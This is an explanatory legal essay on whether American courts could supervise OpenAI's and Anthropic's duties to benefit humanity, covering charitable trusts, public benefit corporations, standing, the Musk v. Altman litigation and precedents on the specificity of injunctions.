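# Can courts supervise an AI organization's compliance with a broad benefit mandate?

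## What would a court be supervising, and what powers would it have?

Most lawsuits end when a court decides who was right, awards money or forbids some act. In a smaller number, the judge orders an organization to change how it works and then supervises the changes, often for years. American judges have supervised school districts, prisons, police departments and a few technology companies this way. Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence now owe much wider legal duties than the ones in those cases. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a duty to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar one. A broad benefit mandate is a legal duty to pursue a public purpose this wide. Both companies are Delaware corporations with headquarters in California, so the relevant law is mostly American.

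### What the developers promised

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also says there that it will consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve it.

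The Charter's four principles commit OpenAI to using its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power"; doing the research needed to make AGI safe; staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities; and cooperating with other institutions. The most concrete promise, made under the safety principle, is to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise is in tension with the principle about staying at the cutting edge, and the only guidance on how to carry it out is that OpenAI will settle the specifics case by case.

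OpenAI's founding documents also contained an openness obligation, meaning a duty to publish, share or license research, code, models, data or technical interfaces. The certificate of incorporation of December 8, 2015, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, states that OpenAI will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek to" and "when applicable" give OpenAI considerable discretion. OpenAI was firmer with the Internal Revenue Service in 2016, saying that it would regularly release its research results and share its software under open source licenses, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Two years later, OpenAI predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

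The wording of OpenAI's mission has changed repeatedly. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the statements in the company's annual tax filings. The earliest included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", which was gone by the filing for 2020. In the filings for 2022 and 2023, the company aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 dropped both the word "safely" and the clause about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, said that without an explicit mention of safety, it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety. OpenAI responds that it changed the wording to serve the same goal.

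Ebrahim's worry is fair, but a tax filing only describes the mission, and a judge would start from the certificate of incorporation, which has also changed. The 2015 version does not mention AGI, while the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) lists five "core principles", the first of which is democratization, while the Charter has four. Anyone who asks a court to enforce OpenAI's promise will first have to show which text contains it.

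Anthropic's promise is shorter. Its stated public benefit, in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found in copies from the State of Delaware that the company's first certificate, from 2021, ended instead with "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Neither version promises open source. Anthropic (2026) reports its own progress under five headings that it chose itself, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone.

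### Three legal forms

How strongly a sentence about humanity binds a developer depends on the kind of document in which it stands.

A broad benefit mandate can be the purpose of a charity. A charity must use its property for the purposes in its founding document, and OpenAI's 2015 certificate made its property "irrevocably dedicated" to them. The law treats such property much like property in a charitable trust, which the trustee must use for a charitable purpose. The state attorney general is the main enforcer. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". A charity has no stockholders, so its directors don't have to weigh investors' returns against its purpose.

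A broad benefit mandate can also be the stated benefit of a public benefit corporation (PBC). This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its certificate. Humanity's benefit is then one of three considerations that the directors weigh. Experts interviewed for the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought that this gave Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its own success. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expected the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". That test may come soon, since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026),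 raised a record $81.3 billion.

A developer can also make its promise to a public authority in a signed agreement. OpenAI did this in October 2025 with the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or the California memorandum, which sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. An agreement can be far more specific than a purpose clause because it can set dates, require reports and name officers. But it binds only the parties, and only to what its terms state.

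The OpenAI Charter by itself is none of these. It is a statement of policy, and what legal weight it has comes from the agreements with the attorneys general. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, welcomes the return of the promise to stop competing and assist. It also points out that the promise would have to be in the PBC's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and that it is not there.

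OpenAI has used all three forms. It started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary, under the nonprofit's control, to pay for larger-scale research. In December 2024 it proposed a PBC that would run the business on its own, while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was pursuing a separate suit during this period, which later went to trial. The new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time, though it owns only 26% of the stock; Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors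 hold the remaining 47%. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can delay or halt the release of models.

As a result, the same mission now binds two sets of directors differently. The Foundation's directors must advance it as a charitable purpose. The PBC's directors may generally balance it against profit, except on safety and security issues, where they may consider only the mission. All but a couple of the directors sit on both boards.

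### The tools of a court

A court's basic tool is the injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, with penalties for disobeying. A judge can grant one after a trial or, if serious harm is likely before then, a temporary one during the case. Most are simple to state, such as an order to stop using a trademark or to hand over certain records.

A structural injunction is a broader order that reorganizes how an institution works and keeps the court involved for years, because no single act can desegregate a school system or fix a prison's medical care. The terms often come from the two sides, who settle and ask the judge to enter their settlement as a court order, called a consent decree. If a company breaks a consent decree, it has disobeyed a court and the judge who signed the decree can act directly, whereas the other side usually has to bring a new claim for breach of contract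 to enforce an ordinary settlement.

Disobeying a court order is contempt. Civil contempt is meant to compel compliance, for example through a fine that grows each day until the organization complies, or jail for an official who could comply but refuses. It can also compensate people harmed by the disobedience. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and carries more of the protections of a criminal trial.

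Judges have neither the hours nor the staff to inspect a cell block or read a company's test results, so they appoint people to help:

| Appointee | What the person does | Who runs the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Checks whether the organization obeys the order and reports on it | Its own managers |
| Special master | Finds facts, settles disputes or oversees compliance on the judge's behalf, subject to the judge's review | Its own managers |
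| Receiver | Takes over all or part of the organization | The receiver, in place of the managers |

Courts use these titles loosely, and some judges have given a "monitor" most of the work of a special master. Receivership is the most drastic option. At an AI developer, a court-appointed receiver could control what the company trains and releases, and judges usually appoint one only after milder orders have failed. State courts have much the same powers as federal courts, sometimes under other names.

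### One order from beginning to end

A hypothetical lab is a charity whose certificate commits it to developing AI for the benefit of humanity and to publishing its safety research. For two years it publishes nothing, and it releases three models before its safety committee has seen the test results.

The state attorney general opens the lawsuit by filing a complaint that sets out the duty, the facts and the order she wants. The lab asks the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that "benefit of humanity" is too vague to enforce. The judge lets the case proceed, and the attorney general's lawyers obtain internal emails and question the lab's staff under oath. After a trial, the judge finds the lab liable because it broke its commitment to publish and its directors failed in their duty by allowing the release of the three models.

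Rather than wait for the judge to write a remedy, the parties negotiate a five-year consent decree. The lab will give its safety committee full test results thirty days before every release and publish its safety evaluations within sixty days afterward, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It will also pay a monitor, who will have access to staff and records and will report to the court twice a year. The judge signs the decree after checking that its terms are lawful and fair.

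The monitor's third report shows that two releases complied with the decree, but that the committee had only nine days with the results for another, instead of the required thirty. The lab replies that this was a minor update to an old model, not a "release." The attorney general files a contempt motion. In federal court she would need clear and convincing evidence that the lab had violated a clear command, and many state courts are about as demanding. If the decree defines "release" to include updates, the judge can impose a daily fine until the lab delays the model and gives the committee its thirty days. If the decree leaves the meaning unclear, the lab may well avoid being held in contempt, and the practical result will be a better definition.

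By the fourth year, the lab has stopped releasing its strongest models and uses them only inside the company, where the decree does not apply. The attorney general moves for modification, a change in the order's terms. Under the test that the Supreme Court set for federal courts in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County* (1992), she would have to show that the facts or law have changed significantly and that her revision suits the change. The lab can also seek modification to get out of a term that has become unworkable. The court's supervision ends with termination of the decree, either when the five years run out or earlier if the judge finds that the lab has complied for long enough. The lab's charitable purpose remains in its certificate, but someone who thinks the lab has violated it again must file a new complaint.

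### Judging a breach and supervising compliance

The judge in this story did two jobs that people often treat as one. Until she found the lab liable, she was deciding whether it had broken a promise. The events were over, both sides had presented their evidence, and she had to decide only once. After she issued the decree, she was supervising whether the lab kept its promise. She relied on a monitor to tell her what was happening, and the lab kept changing its products while the order stayed the same.

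Judging a past breach of the real mandates would be much easier than supervising ongoing compliance with them. If the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project were legally binding, a judge in 2032 might have to decide whether OpenAI broke it in 2028. She would have the company's forecasts from the time, testimony from the people who made them, and knowledge of what happened afterward. The case would be hard, but of a familiar kind. To supervise the same promise from today, a court would need somebody to estimate, month after month, whether any rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years and whether that rival deserves help, early enough for an order to make a difference. The 2015 wording on open source raises a similar but smaller problem, because the court would have to interpret "when applicable" again for each new model.

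A court might be able to rule that a developer had betrayed its mission, yet be unable to keep the developer to that mission afterward. Supervision is the second of these tasks. The ruling is relevant because a court can normally supervise an organization only after finding a breach, or after a settlement that makes a finding unnecessary.

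## Who can bring the mandate before a court, and how have courts enforced charitable purposes?

A court can hear a claim only if someone with standing, the legal right to bring that claim, files it. The people a broad benefit mandate is meant to help almost never have standing.

### Why humanity cannot sue

If a trustee misuses money held in trust for two grandchildren, the grandchildren can sue. A charitable trust instead serves a purpose, such as relieving poverty or promoting research, and the people who might benefit are too numerous and uncertain to list. Courts have long feared that if any of them could sue, charities would spend their donations on lawyers. In federal court, the Constitution also requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury of her own, and an interest in safe AI that everyone shares will rarely qualify.

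The state attorney general therefore sues on the public's behalf. Enforcement suffers when the attorney general is short of staff or has other priorities. Attorneys general also make agreements with charities, as those of California and Delaware did with OpenAI, and outsiders usually can't challenge the terms. For example, the alumni association of the Milton Hershey School, a Pennsylvania charity school for poor children, went to court when the state's attorney general replaced a 2002 reform agreement with one the alumni thought weaker. In 2006 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the association had no standing, although its members had grown up in the school's care.

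### Directors and donors

Since 1964, California has let a few people besides the attorney general sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, most of the trustees of a charitable medical college wanted to switch it from teaching osteopathy to teaching conventional medicine, and a minority sued to stop them. The California Supreme Court let the minority proceed without the attorney general because it saw "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". Trustees are few and already have a duty to manage the charity, so the court did not expect them to harass the charity with lawsuits. The ruling gave the minority only a right to be heard. The college went on teaching conventional medicine and is now the medical school of the University of California, Irvine.

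By the same reasoning, a single dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation could probably sue to enforce its mission. She would know far more than any outsider, but she would have to sue her colleagues while still on the board.

Donors have gained standing more slowly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the change through a 2005 case, *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. A donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on the condition that the money would go to another California medical school if UCLA did not meet the terms. UCLA took the money and failed to hire a qualified professor. When the donor sued, UCLA argued that only the attorney general could bring the case, but the appeals court disagreed. The Restatement of Trusts, an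 influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, expressly denied standing to the settlor, the person who creates a trust, in its 1959 edition but grants it in its 2012 edition.

Even in California, the right to sue depends on the claim:

| Claim against a California charity | Who can bring it, besides the attorney general | Elon Musk's position as a donor and former director of OpenAI |
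|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | The charity or a member on its behalf, an officer, a director, a person with a sufficient interest in the assets, or a person whom the attorney general authorizes | The judge let him sue |
| Self-dealing by directors | The charity or a member on its behalf, an officer, a director, or a person whom the attorney general authorizes | The judge dismissed the claim |
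| Removal of a director | A director or a minimum number of members | OpenAI argued that he had no right to ask; the judge never ruled |

A relator is a person whom the attorney general authorizes to sue in this way. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who joined his suit, both asked for that status. The attorney general had not replied by March 2025. Their complaint named him as a defendant because he had not responded to their efforts to bring him in as a plaintiff.

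### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Fewer parties can enforce a PBC's stated benefit. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, which creates the directors' duty to balance, says that they owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit. Directors satisfy the balancing requirement if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested. A board that reads the safety reports, discusses them and then takes the more profitable course will nearly always pass this test. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty, so directors are unlikely to pay damages for it.

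Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, owning shares worth at least $2 million is also enough. The plaintiffs must also meet the ordinary conditions for stockholder suits.

The threshold is far higher for OpenAI than for Anthropic. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) values OpenAI's for-profit business at $800 billion, which makes a 2% stake worth $16 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation both own far more than that, but Microsoft has little financial reason to sue for less profit, and nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they would be suing. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq, a national exchange, since the public offering that CBS News reported in November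 2026, so its threshold is $2 million, which an advocacy group and a few sympathetic investors could put together.

Persuading a court to enforce the mandate would be harder than bringing the case. Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and no court appears to have enforced such a corporation's public benefit against its directors since then.

### *Musk v. Altman*: was there a trust?

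The most thorough test so far of an AI developer's charitable purpose came from a donor, Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in federal court in California, and he later added Microsoft. The complaint eventually contained 26 claims, many about competition. Its central theory was that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit and to be open source.

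No gift agreement recorded these terms. Musk relied on emails, including one from September 2017 in which he refused to keep funding OpenAI without "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was skeptical at a hearing in February 2025, telling Musk's lawyer that "it's just a lot of money to do on a handshake", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025).

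Musk sought an injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion while the case was pending. The judge refused, calling the existence of a trust a "toss-up" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). But she said that if there was a trust, preventing a breach would be in the public interest, and using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit would cause irreparable harm. She took OpenAI's purpose from its certificate of incorporation, and she offered a fast trial on the trust claim alone. Fortune (2025) explained that Musk's standing also depended on whether a trust existed, because without one he had no right to challenge the conversion.

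OpenAI (2025) then asked the judge to end the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. She refused in January 2026. Musk's money had reached OpenAI through donor-advised funds, accounts that a financial firm legally owns and from which the donor recommends grants. OpenAI argued in part that Musk had given up any legal interest when he paid into them. The judge replied that this view would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts".

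OpenAI's other main argument, which matters more for broad mandates, was that Musk had only supported its general mission. A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. The judge answered with an example from the Restatement, in which a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust even though a research hospital does medical research anyway. So a purpose can be as broad as "medical research" and still bind the recipient. Whether Musk had attached his two terms was a question for the trial.

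The lawsuit also gave Musk's lawyers evidence that no outsider would otherwise have seen. Brockman had kept private notes in 2017, while he and Altman were assuring Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit. He wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added that if they were running a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". The notes are some of Musk's best evidence, and they show how much a court can learn about a developer's past intentions once a case gets this far.

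### What Musk asked the court to supervise

The judge let Musk sue as a donor but dismissed his derivative claims, which sought a remedy for the nonprofit itself. That dismissal became a problem when Musk changed the remedies he wanted. In January 2026, his lawyers sought more than $100 billion for him in disgorgement, the surrender of wrongful gains. Three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, gave up any money for himself and asked for five orders instead. Altman and Brockman would lose their positions and hand their equity and other gains to the charity. Microsoft and anyone else who had profited at the charity's expense would also hand over their gains. The court would undo the for-profit restructuring, including the changes that the attorneys general had approved in October 2025.

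The remaining request was for a permanent structural injunction requiring OpenAI and any successor to keep what Musk saw as its founding commitments, which were "safety-first" development, open research and AI that benefits humanity broadly instead of a small group of investors. "Any future product release, capital raise, or corporate transaction" that touched these commitments would have fallen under the court's continuing jurisdiction and contempt power. This seems to be the closest supervision of an AI developer's mission that anyone has asked a court to provide. The notice does not define "safety-first", and it proposes no monitor or technical committee, so a dispute over whether to release a model would have gone straight to Judge Gonzalez Rogers.

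OpenAI (2026) called Musk's proposal "not remotely administrable". It argued that the judge would have to police business decisions as they arose, "without endpoint or any workable limiting principle", and would displace the attorneys general, who had spent over a year reviewing the company's structure. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but the judge had raised a similar worry at the hearing in 2025, about a request that would have lasted only until the end of the case. "Your [proposed] language would effectively have me running the business," she told Musk's lawyer. Ten days before the trial, she doubted whether Musk could seek the expanded remedies at all (Swift and Miller, 2026, *As OpenAI trial looms, Musk's new proposed remedies draw US judge's skepticism*).

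Musk's request went further than the precedents he cited. In a 2018 case that the attorney general brought against the Wounded Warriors Support Group, a California court removed a charity's directors and appointed a receiver after a jury verdict. The attorney general also appointed an independent overseer for the J. Paul Getty Trust, which runs the Getty Museum, after the trust's head committed financial misconduct. Both cases concerned the misuse of a charity's money, which an accountant can trace. Neither involved a judge reviewing whether the charity's current work served its mission well enough.

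### The verdict

The trial opened on April 27, 2026. Nine jurors would advise the judge on whether OpenAI was liable, and she had said that she would very likely follow their verdict, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. She alone would choose the remedies. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust. They also pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the business, worth roughly $200 billion, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported.

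The jury did not reach any of this. A claim for breach of charitable trust must be filed within three years, so Musk was too late if he knew or should have known of the breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent Musk the terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have seen the full extent of the change until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The judge had twice declined to decide this issue before trial because the facts were in dispute.

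The jury began deliberating on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, and reached a verdict in less than two hours (Ruwitch, 2026). Meanwhile, the judge began hearing testimony on remedies from Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. The jurors unanimously found that Musk's claims came too late, including the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims.

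Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or what a court could have ordered. The jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, about timing, although William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters that they had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". The only witness on remedies was an expert on money, and the verdict ended the hearing before the judge had to decide whether to order the proposed supervision.

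Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported in late May that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on competition law. The appeal will be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes the judge as seeing "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding in this case, which was why she was "prepared to dismiss on the spot". If Musk wins on appeal, the likely result is another trial about the breach, and the courts would still be far from deciding on supervision.

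The three-year time limit is a serious obstacle to private enforcement of a broad mandate. An organization usually drifts from a broad purpose in small steps, each of which it can defend. A donor who sues at the first step may have too little to prove, but waiting risks missing the deadline, because the three years may run from that first step. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, which is another reason the mandate depends so heavily on that office.

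### The Buck Trust

*Musk v. Altman* ended before the judge had to decide how far to second-guess a charity's leaders. Courts have decided that question in older cases unrelated to technology. One of the best known involved cy pres (Law French for "as near as possible"), the power of a court to adapt a charitable purpose that has become impossible, impracticable or illegal. If a donor leaves money to treat a disease that is later eradicated, the court can redirect it to a related disease instead of letting the gift fail. Many states now also allow cy pres if the original purpose has become wasteful.

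Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left her fortune for the needy of Marin County, north of San Francisco, and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. The fortune was mostly shares in an oil company, worth around $10 million. Then Shell bought the company, and by the mid-1980s the trust held about $400 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, thought it absurd to spend so much on one of the richest counties in the country while people in neighboring counties went without. In 1984 it asked the Marin County Superior Court to apply cy pres so that it could spend part of the income elsewhere in the Bay Area. The county and the attorney general opposed the request.

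After a trial lasting months, Judge Homer Thompson refused in 1986 to let the trust's money be spent outside Marin County. He reasoned that spending it in Marin was plainly possible, and that neither greater need elsewhere nor a more efficient use made Buck's purpose impracticable. The San Francisco Foundation gave up the trust, and a new Marin Community Foundation took over. The court retained jurisdiction over the trust and provided for part of the income to support major projects in the county whose benefits would reach beyond it, including a research institute on aging.

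A court has supervised this charity, which has a broad purpose, for decades. But the trustees and the court disagreed over the one narrow term in the gift, its restriction to Marin County. "Charitable, religious or educational purposes" covers almost anything a foundation might do, and the judge did not have to decide which of those things was best. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is the requirement that the nonprofit keep control of the business. A judge can check who appoints the directors much as she can check whether a grant went to Marin.

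A developer seldom has grounds to ask a court to change a mandate to benefit humanity under cy pres, since a purpose this broad hardly ever becomes impossible. OpenAI did not need cy pres to stop publishing its models, because the wording "when applicable" already allowed this.

### The Hershey Trust

The 2002 dispute over the Hershey Trust was about a business decision. The trust, which supports the Milton Hershey School, held about 77% of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company and had more than half of its wealth in the company's stock. Trustees ordinarily have a duty to spread their investments, and in July the board began looking for a buyer for the company. The people of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked the local court that handles trusts to step in.

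In September Judge Warren Morgan barred any sale without the court's approval. A state appeals court upheld the order, accepting that the attorney general could challenge the trustees' use of a power they legally held if that use would harm the public. The trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing gum company, and abandoned the sale.

Few courts have second-guessed trustees as boldly as the court did in the Hershey case, where the trustees were neither stealing nor trying to change the trust's purpose. It is doubtful that the order helped the children the trust exists to serve. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates from movements in Hershey's share price that the intervention cost the trust itself roughly $850 million. Much of the public pressure came from the town's residents, who were not the trust's main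 beneficiaries but did vote in Pennsylvania. An attorney general who enforces a duty to "all of humanity" also answers to the voters of one state, and many California voters work for AI companies or depend on the taxes those companies pay.

Judges seem more willing to intervene in the two older cases than in *Musk v. Altman*, but the orders in those cases were also easier to give. The Marin judge held trustees to a boundary the donor had set, and the Hershey judge stopped a single expected transaction, so both orders kept things as they were. To make OpenAI pursue safe and widely shared AI, a court would have to tell its directors what to do next, which would require a much more exact instruction than either the certificate or Musk's proposed injunction contains.

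## Can "benefit humanity" be turned into an order that can be obeyed?

A federal judge would have to be precise in telling OpenAI's directors what to do. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires every injunction to "state its terms specifically" and to describe the required or forbidden acts "in reasonable detail". The rule doesn't let a judge refer to another document for those details, so she can't just order OpenAI to obey its certificate of incorporation or its Charter, even after finding that it violated them. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes about Delaware corporations, has a similar rule, and California courts won't punish anyone for disobeying an unclear order.

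### Why an order has to be specific

The Supreme Court explained the reason for the rule in a dispute over pay on the Philadelphia docks. Employers sometimes told longshoremen who had come for an 8 a.m. start to return at 1 p.m. The union thought that in bad weather the men should get four hours' pay for the morning, while the employers thought they should get one. An arbitrator sided with the employers in June 1965. After two more work stoppages, a district judge ordered the union "to comply with and to abide by" the arbitrator's award.

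The union's lawyer asked the judge what the order meant, because he thought the new disputes differed from the one the arbitrator had settled. The judge told him he would have to work that out himself. When work stopped again in February 1966, the judge held the union in contempt and fined it $100,000 a day, still without explaining what it had done wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out both the fine and the order in *International Longshoremen's Association, Local 1291 v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967). It said the award contained "only an abstract conclusion of law, not an operative command", and that contempt, already a "potent weapon", becomes "a deadly one" when nobody can understand the decree behind it. OpenAI's mission is abstract in the same way. If a judge copied it into an order, the company's lawyers would have to ask her what the company had to do.

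Appeals courts apply the rule strictly. During a lawsuit over women's sports, a district judge ordered Stephen F. Austin State University in Texas to "preserve" its women's varsity teams, including beach volleyball, bowling and golf. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the order was not specific enough. Yet an order to preserve a bowling team is much clearer than an order to pursue Musk's "safety-first" development would be.

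A similar concern for fairness limits contempt. After a bankruptcy court released Bradley Taggart from his old debts, two former business partners kept pursuing him for legal fees. The Ninth Circuit excused them because they believed in good faith that the court's order did not cover those fees. Ballotpedia's *Taggart v. Lorenzen* describes how the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in 2019. A court may find contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. The test is objective, so people are usually safe if they read the order reasonably, even if the judge reads it differently, but sincerity alone does not protect them. Under an order to benefit humanity, an AI developer could reasonably defend almost any decision. It could release a powerful model because millions of people will find it useful, or withhold the same model because a few might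 misuse it.

The Supreme Court is now considering whether a court can hold an organization in contempt for conduct that its order doesn't mention. In 2021 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over *Musk v. Altman*, ordered Apple to stop prohibiting app developers from steering users to other ways to pay. Apple then allowed links to outside payment pages but charged a commission of 12% to 27% on the purchases. The injunction did not mention commissions, as the Federalist Society points out, but the judge held Apple in contempt for violating its "spirit", and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Most federal appeals courts limit contempt to an order's clear text, according to AEI, a think tank. In June 2026 the justices agreed to decide between the two approaches in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc.* (2026).

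The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, has also rejected the "spirit" standard (AppleInsider, *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments*, 2026). But 32 states and the District of Columbia support the contempt ruling (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026). Epic argues that Apple's standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Law360, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). OpenAI and Anthropic are both based within the Ninth Circuit, so the decision will affect how easily they could follow the letter of a federal order while defeating its aim. But even under the "spirit" standard, a judge needs an order with a definite aim, which the order against Apple had.

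### An order to be "reasonable"

In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, refused to enforce an order that depended on the word "reasonable", even though courts use that word constantly and it is much narrower than "beneficial".

LabMD was a laboratory that tested patients for cancer. Around 2005, somebody broke company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music, on the billing manager's computer. The manager had marked her documents folder for sharing, so anyone on a network of millions of people could download a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a data security firm, found the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to get the file.

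The FTC charged that LabMD's data security as a whole was unreasonable, although it could have ordered the company to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs. An administrative judge at the agency dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that consumers had suffered or were likely to suffer substantial harm. In 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order would have lasted at least twenty years, with penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation or each day of a continuing one.

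In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), Judge Gerald Tjoflat accepted for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unlawful, but he still threw out the FTC's order. He explained why by imagining an attempt to enforce it. The FTC tells a district judge that LabMD's program lacks some measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. Since the order never mentions x, the judge has no basis for choosing between them, and the FTC can't prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge orders x anyway, she has changed the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it. The FTC may then ask for "y", and later "z". Tjoflat warned that the FTC would eventually be running LabMD like a chief executive, with the judge handling its daily operations.

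The same argument would apply to an order to develop AI safely. For example, a monitor might believe that a reasonable developer would check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, while the developer's expert considers that check unreliable. Experts agree less about AI safety than about data security, so the judge would have even less basis for deciding between them than in Tjoflat's example.

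*LabMD* binds only the federal courts in three states, and the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy calls it "quite narrow". The blog also points out that, to satisfy the court, the FTC may have to dictate security measures in detail, which is the kind of micromanagement the court wanted to avoid. A judge in an AI case would have the same problem, because she would have to write specific requirements into the order at the start, when she knows least about what the developer will build.

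### An order to keep a supermarket open

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached a similar conclusion in 1997. Argyll Stores had leased a Safeway supermarket in a Sheffield shopping center until 2014 and had promised to keep it "open for retail trade". The store lost about £70,000 in a year, and Argyll closed it in May 1995. The landlord sued, and the Court of Appeal ordered Argyll to trade there for the rest of the lease or until another tenant took over. The Lords overturned the order.

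English judges had long refused to order anyone to run a business because it would require constant supervision. In *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd* (reported in Estates Gazette), Lord Hoffmann explained that this meant the two sides could keep returning to court indefinitely for rulings on whether Argyll was running its shop properly, not that the judge would have to visit it. Each ruling would be expensive because a finding of contempt is so serious, and the managers would make ordinary decisions "under a sword of Damocles".

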